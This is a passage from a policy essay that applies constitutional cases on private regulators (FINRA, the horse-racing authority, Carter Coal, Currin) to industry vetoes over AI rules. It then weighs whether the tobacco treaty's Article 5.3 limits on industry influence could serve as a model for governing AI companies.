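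Part of this disagreement is about how much a challenger must prove in advance, so it may narrow when somebody challenges a particular search or fine. The timing of review will still matter when a penalty does most of its damage immediately. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. Brokers cannot do business with the public outside FINRA, so a later review might not have saved the firm. But the court let FINRA's proceedings continue and did not decide whether FINRA as a whole was unconstitutional. The Fifth Circuit has also avoided that question. It noted that the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove its directors and withdraw its authority to regulate, while the FTC can do none of this to the horse-racing body.

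An industry-funded AI body that could stop a release would have the same problem. If a company replaces its models every few months, a wrongful refusal lasting two months could take up most of a model's useful life. A statute could avoid this by having the body recommend refusals and a government official decide on them within a few days. The official would then also be responsible for the decision.

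### What a statute for AI would face

Applied to the earlier example of how long outside testers get with a model, the cases suggest different results for different kinds of statute.

| What the statute would let developers do | Closest case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a testing period that binds the firms that disagree | *Carter Coal* | Unlawful |
| Propose a period that an agency can approve, reject or change | *Adkins* | Lawful |
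| Propose a period that an agency must approve if it is consistent with the statute | Horse-racing law before its amendment | Unlawful, according to the Fifth Circuit |
| Vote on a period that Congress or an agency has already set | *Currin* and *Rock Royal* | Probably lawful |
| Write the period with an agency, with a binding arbitrator if they disagree | The 2016 Amtrak ruling | Unlawful if the firms would be regulating competitors |
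| Penalise a firm before any official reviews the case | The horse-racing cases and *Alpine* | Appeals courts disagree |

Government approval does not always make industry-written rules lawful either. In *Schechter Poultry* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the president could approve almost any code of fair competition that an industry proposed. The president had the final say, but Congress had given him virtually no standard to apply. A statute that let the president make the White House accord's principles binding whenever he approved of the companies' draft could fail for the same reason.

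A veto held by AI developers would probably have to follow the farm model, in which firms vote on a finished rule. It is uncertain whether courts would uphold it, for two reasons. First, the growers in *Currin* voted on whether to apply one scheme that Congress had described in detail, whereas AI developers would more likely have a standing veto over every future rule an agency wrote. They could use it to bargain over each draft, as Amtrak could, and a court might decide that they were helping to write the rules. Second, the voters would be the regulated firms, and a majority could impose a rule on competitors that voted against it. *Carter Coal* condemned this when the majority wrote the rule, and *Currin* allowed a vote when officials or Congress wrote it. The Supreme Court has not considered a case between the two.

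A veto over a rival's product would be much more vulnerable to constitutional challenge than a veto over a general rule. In *Seattle Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), the Court struck down a city ordinance that let a charity build a home for elderly poor people only if the owners of two-thirds of the nearby property consented. The neighbours had no standard to follow and could refuse for selfish reasons. A law that let established developers decide whether a newcomer could release its model would have the same defect. The constitutional limit applies to states and cities as well.

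The Supreme Court may soon settle some of this. Both sides in the Fifth Circuit case and the losing side in the Sixth Circuit case have asked it to hear the horse-racing dispute, and the federal government has asked it to reverse the Fifth Circuit. The petitions were still pending on 8 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. A ruling on enforcement would bear directly on an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, but it might not cover vetoes. The Sixth Circuit left open whether an agency's supervision is always enough to make private regulation lawful, because the parties had assumed that it was.

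How such a body chooses its board is another open question. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the horse-racing Authority's directors exercise federal power and are therefore officers of the United States, whom only the president, a department head or a court may appoint. Cato filed a brief making this argument, which the Fifth Circuit rejected because it considers the Authority a private body. If the Supreme Court accepted the argument, Thomas's plan to let developers elect representatives to an AI regulator's board would need rewriting, because the government would have to appoint them.

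These constitutional limits mainly protect firms from one another. When developers block a rule, it imposes no duty on any of them, so none has much reason to sue. The people the rule would have protected might want to sue, but, as Pierce pointed out, courts often refuse to hear their cases. A veto could therefore last for years without a judge ruling on it.

A veto can also be lawful but bad policy. *Currin* would probably support a statute under which an agency's testing rule took effect only if four of the six developers in the earlier example consented, even though the agency would have to cut the testing period from 90 days to 40 to win their votes. If the statute required all six to agree, no developer could complain that its competitors had imposed a rule on it. The constitutional objection would then be weakest, but no testing period, however short, could pass.

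## Tobacco: the case for keeping an industry out of policymaking

The law upheld in *Currin* gave tobacco growers a vote on whether a federal rule would apply to their markets. Most governments have since promised to do nearly the opposite on smoking. More than 180 countries have joined the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which took effect in 2005. Article 5.3 obliges them to protect their health policies on tobacco "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022), in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?*, call the treaty the only such convention that explicitly tries to manage the risks from one named industry.

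The article is binding but only a sentence long. In November 2008 the member countries adopted guidelines for carrying it out, which each country should follow as far as its own law permits. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. The main recommendations are these:

- Officials should meet the industry only when strictly necessary to regulate it, and in public where possible, with notice beforehand and published records afterwards.
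- Governments should refuse partnerships with the industry, non-binding agreements, draft laws that it has written, and voluntary codes that it offers in place of enforceable rules.
- Officials should declare and sell any direct interests in tobacco, and say so if they plan to take a job in the industry. Nobody whom the industry employs should sit on a body that sets tobacco or health policy.
- Companies should regularly report their production, marketing, lobbying and political donations, and pay a penalty if they give false information.
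- Governments should give the industry no subsidies or tax breaks.

Even a strict reading of Article 5.3 allows tobacco companies to comment openly on proposed laws, though it rules out joint drafting, industry drafts and nearly all private meetings. For *Who calls the shots in tobacco control policy?*, Kuijpers, Kunst and Willemsen (2019) interviewed officials, politicians, academics and campaigners in six European countries. In Finland and Ireland, which read the article strictly, companies may send in their views on a proposed law, but officials do not negotiate with them. A few interviewees said that the industry sometimes had useful things to say about how a rule would work in practice.

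### The documents behind Article 5.3

Such a rule probably required evidence, not just suspicion. In 1995 researchers began to publish studies of the tobacco companies' internal documents. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) summarises what these showed. The companies had known for decades that their products were addictive and caused cancer, had denied it, and had designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. They paid leading academics to study other causes of cancer and heart disease, which drew attention away from smoking even when the research was technically sound. They also ran programmes to discourage young people from smoking, typically with governments, but the companies' real purpose was to fend off regulation.

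Britain's experience shows what the companies gained from cooperation. The government took advice from a committee that included scientists nominated by the industry, and it relied on voluntary agreements. Under the first agreement, in 1972, cigarette packs carried "health hints" such as "leave a long stub". Britain did not make warnings compulsory until 1991, and then they had to cover only 6 percent of the pack. A 1989 planning document written for a large British-based tobacco company shows that the companies knew such agreements did not work. The companies supported the agreements because they held off compulsory rules and gave the industry credibility with ministers.

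Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show that the industry meant to shift policy. Critics can seldom prove that intent, but the tobacco companies had written theirs down. After examining the documents, a WHO expert committee concluded that the industry had acted for years with "the express intention of subverting the role of governments". It is less certain how much the companies changed British policy. Margaret Thatcher's government opposed the European directive that led to the compulsory warnings, and it may have done so with little persuasion from the industry.

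### How far governments have complied

Most governments have done little of what they agreed to. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) checked 155 countries against 24 of the recommendations and found that governments had implemented 16 percent of them. Only eight countries had adopted more than half. Most of the compliance came from general laws on conflicts of interest and political donations, which countries had passed for other reasons. The researchers warn that their figures may be too low, because countries' own reports were poor and few governments answered their questions.

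Measures that governments adopted because of the treaty usually bound only the health ministry, so the industry lobbied other parts of government. The European Commission's health department began publishing records of its meetings with tobacco companies in 2011. An official quoted in *European Union implementation of Article 5.3* said the companies then "totally ignored" that department and lobbied the others, though the official immediately softened the claim. The industry also worked through parliaments. In Slovenia, 38 members of parliament proposed delaying plain cigarette packs by three years, and the country's anti-corruption commission released documents showing that they had copied their written justification from industry lobbyists. In Malaysia, a deputy health minister admitted in parliament that lobbying by tobacco and vaping companies had led to the removal of a clause that would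 have barred anyone born from 2007 onwards from buying tobacco. *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) reports both cases.

The rules have changed some officials' habits. When Bangladesh was preparing its 2005 tobacco law, the health ministry invited British American Tobacco to join the committee. *‘A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company’* reports that the ministry has since largely accepted the idea of keeping companies out, although other ministries hardly know about it. *Understanding the dynamics of notification and implementation of Article 5.3* quotes a health official in the Indian state of Mizoram who refused a contact because "I'm not supposed to interact."

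### Does exclusion reduce smoking?

The interference index, which Assunta wrote for a campaign group, is the usual way to compare countries. Civil society groups score their own governments from public information, and a higher score means more interference. The 2025 edition covers 100 countries. Of the 90 also in the previous edition, 46 got worse, 34 improved and 10 did not change.

*Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 countries' 2019 scores on the interference index with their later tobacco policies and smoking rates. A score 10 points higher was associated with policies about 0.9 points weaker on a scale from 6 to 29, and with a daily smoking rate 1.7 percentage points higher. But elsewhere the article reports a policy difference of about 0.55 points, which is not statistically significant.

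The part of the index closest to Article 5.3 covers preventive measures, such as requiring officials to disclose meetings with the industry. Countries with fewer of these measures had weaker tobacco policies, but Lee and colleagues found no significant link between the measures and smoking. They tested seven parts of the index against policy, and only this one had a statistically significant link. If the seven were independent and none had any effect, there would still be about a 30 percent chance of at least one significant result.

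The index also partly measures the weak laws it is supposed to explain. New Zealand fell from 2nd to 53rd place between 2023 and 2025, and RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025) lists the repeal of its smokefree generation laws among the main reasons. If repealing a tobacco law raises a country's interference score, high scores will go with weak laws whether or not interference weakened them. Brunei, meanwhile, has the lowest interference score, yet the share of its people who use tobacco fell only from 16.7 percent in 2000 to 16.2 percent in 2020.

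Kuijpers and colleagues studied bans on displaying tobacco in shops in six countries, and did their interviews in 2017. Their study shows why the effect of Article 5.3 is so hard to isolate.

| Country | Reading of Article 5.3 | Tobacco industry at home | Health campaign groups | Display ban in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Ireland | Strict | Largely gone | Strong | Yes |
| Netherlands | Strict | Largely gone | Strong | No |
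| Belgium | Transparency only | Largely gone | Organised, less coordinated | No |
| Germany, Italy | Transparency only | Large | Weak or absent | No |

The two countries with a ban read Article 5.3 strictly, but they also had strong campaign groups and hardly any tobacco jobs to protect. The Netherlands met all three conditions and still had no ban, though its parliament voted for one that year. Ireland adopted its ban in 2002, three years before the treaty took effect, so Article 5.3 cannot have caused it. A strict reading may be partly a sign that the health side has already won.

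Ralston and colleagues, who support Article 5.3, call the evidence for its effect at national level "limited". That is fair, but it does not show that excluding the industry fails, because hardly any government has tried most of the recommendations, and little can be inferred about a rule that binds every ministry from one that binds a single ministry.

### Is AI like tobacco?

Some campaigners want similar rules for AI. In Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023), Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 86 percent of the meetings senior Commission officials held on AI that year had been with industry. Vranken wanted limits on lobbying by Big Tech like those on lobbying by tobacco companies.

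Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, provide the most systematic comparison. They drew up a list of 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation, partly from research on tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, and sorted them into five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying, private meetings and donations;
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who own shares in the companies or leave to work for them;
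- market influence, such as setting standards through a group of companies;
- evasion of the law, including retaliation against whistleblowers;
- influence over research and public debate, such as funding academics or playing down harms.

They then searched 100 news articles for these and found 249 instances. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The most common justification for the companies' positions was that regulation stifles innovation.

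The figure of 249 does not measure the extent of capture, which the study by Birhane and colleagues "does not seek to quantify". They also state that the study cannot link any of the methods to a change in a rule. The count depends on the choice of articles, too. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the forum and 3 percent of those from Reuters. Two people read each article and at first recorded exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100, though they later settled their differences by discussion. Many instances involve companies ignoring or stretching laws on copyright, privacy or competition, which is not regulatory capture, at least as Carpenter and Moss define it. The study is useful as a catalogue of what to look for, but its call to treat capture as an "emergency" needs support from other evidence.

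Their remedies are milder than Article 5.3, and they accept that regulators should consider industry's concerns. They endorse proposals from tobacco research and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) for binding rules on contact between officials and companies, a clearer separation of public and private interests, more varied participants, and protection for academic research. They would require declarations of interest in rule-making and at scientific conferences. Because a captured government is unlikely to adopt such rules, they also recommend outside pressure through investigative journalism, independent audits, lawsuits, unions and public campaigns.

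### Where the comparison holds

Gilmore and colleagues argue that what happened with tobacco applies to other industries because the conflict of interest comes from a company's desire to protect its profits, whatever it sells. The product determines only how much harm follows when governments ignore the conflict. Philip Morris International, the cigarette maker, makes a similar point for its own reasons. In a statement quoted by WHO (2025), it supports Article 5.3 and adds that the duty to protect policymaking from vested interests "is not unique to tobacco control".

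AI companies also resemble tobacco companies in their hold on research. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), point out that technology companies restrict access to the data that regulators need, employ large research teams with no duty to publish, and may fund outside academics under lenient disclosure rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of an openly political article on AI policy that did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies.

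The tobacco guidelines justify keeping companies out by pointing to the product itself, which is addictive and deadly. Finland and Ireland both set out to cut smoking to below 5 percent of the population, and neither needs tobacco companies to do well for that to happen. Most governments, by contrast, want people to use AI and want it to be safe. In Crawford and Sobel's model, officials lose nothing by ignoring an adviser whose interests are far enough from their own. A tobacco company advising a government that wants to end smoking is close to that case. How far an AI developer's interests differ from the government's depends on the question. They may differ little on protecting model weights from theft, which the developer wants to do anyway, and a lot on a testing period that delays a release.

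Defenders of the AI industry also stress that the companies hold much of the knowledge about AI. The same was partly true of tobacco companies, which knew things about nicotine that health officials did not. Their internal documents revealed this knowledge after decades of partnership had failed to. The companies' knowledge is therefore a better argument for requiring them to disclose information than for giving them a role in making policy. The need for disclosure is greater with AI, because doctors could establish that smoking kills by studying smokers, whereas nobody outside a company can study a model it has not released.

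AI companies have also been much more open about the dangers of their products than tobacco companies were. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed their models' hacking, and no archive of internal documents shows AI companies plotting to subvert governments. That weakens the case for calling the conflict irreconcilable. But the openness is mostly voluntary, so companies can choose what to release, a concern that experts in Wei and colleagues' study often raised. A company that is frank about hacking may be less frank about copyright, where the evidence could make it lose a lawsuit.

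### Which parts could carry over

Publishing records of meetings would limit officials' access to expertise the least. They could still ask developers anything, and critics could read the answers and reply, which they could not do with the provider workshops in Brussels. But the tobacco rules show that such records can be incomplete. Germany's food and agriculture ministry lists its meetings with the tobacco industry but blacks out large parts of the documents it releases on request. Fooks and colleagues found that most countries publish only dates, names and broad topics, and that rules about meetings leave out letters and phone calls. A rule limited to meetings would not have covered the call that stopped Trump's order in May 2026.

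Fooks and colleagues thought that letting civil society groups observe meetings might be the best protection, though few countries do it. Some discussions of AI must stay secret, such as those about how a model could help someone make a weapon. A few independent experts with security clearance could sit in on these discussions and publish a summary.

Conflict-of-interest rules should also transfer easily to AI, since many countries already apply them to officials in general. A duty to sell direct interests would have gone further than the partial sale required of David Sacks. The ban on company employees in advisory groups has a bigger drawback, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the firms that build them. Governments could hear them as witnesses and leave the recommendations to others.

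The ban on voluntary arrangements is too broad to apply in full. It would rule out the EU's Code of Practice, which is backed by a statute, along with the White House accord, which is not. The narrower recommendation against codes that companies draft as a substitute for law fits the accord much better, since the companies largely wrote it and officials cannot enforce it. Britain's 19 years of voluntary warnings are a reason to worry about such deals. Even so, a government that cannot pass a law may reasonably prefer a weak promise to none, provided it keeps trying for the law.

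Limiting contact to what is "strictly necessary" would be the hardest part to copy. Gilmore and colleagues would have officials develop a policy without companies and consult them, if necessary, about carrying it out. That division is fairly clear for tobacco, but AI officials may need developers' test results to decide whether a rule is needed at all. They could get many of these results through written comments and compulsory reports, with penalties for false reports. Anthropic, for example, pointed out plain mistakes in SB 1047 in a public letter, which did not require a private meeting.

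Any such rules would have to cover the whole government. Health ministries at least wanted smoking to fall, but responsibility for AI is spread across departments of commerce, defence, finance and justice, some of which buy the companies' products or rely on the companies for economic growth. Germany and Italy, where tobacco still provided jobs and exports, interpreted Article 5.3 loosely. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, never ratified the tobacco treaty, and its interference score of 94 is the third worst in the index.
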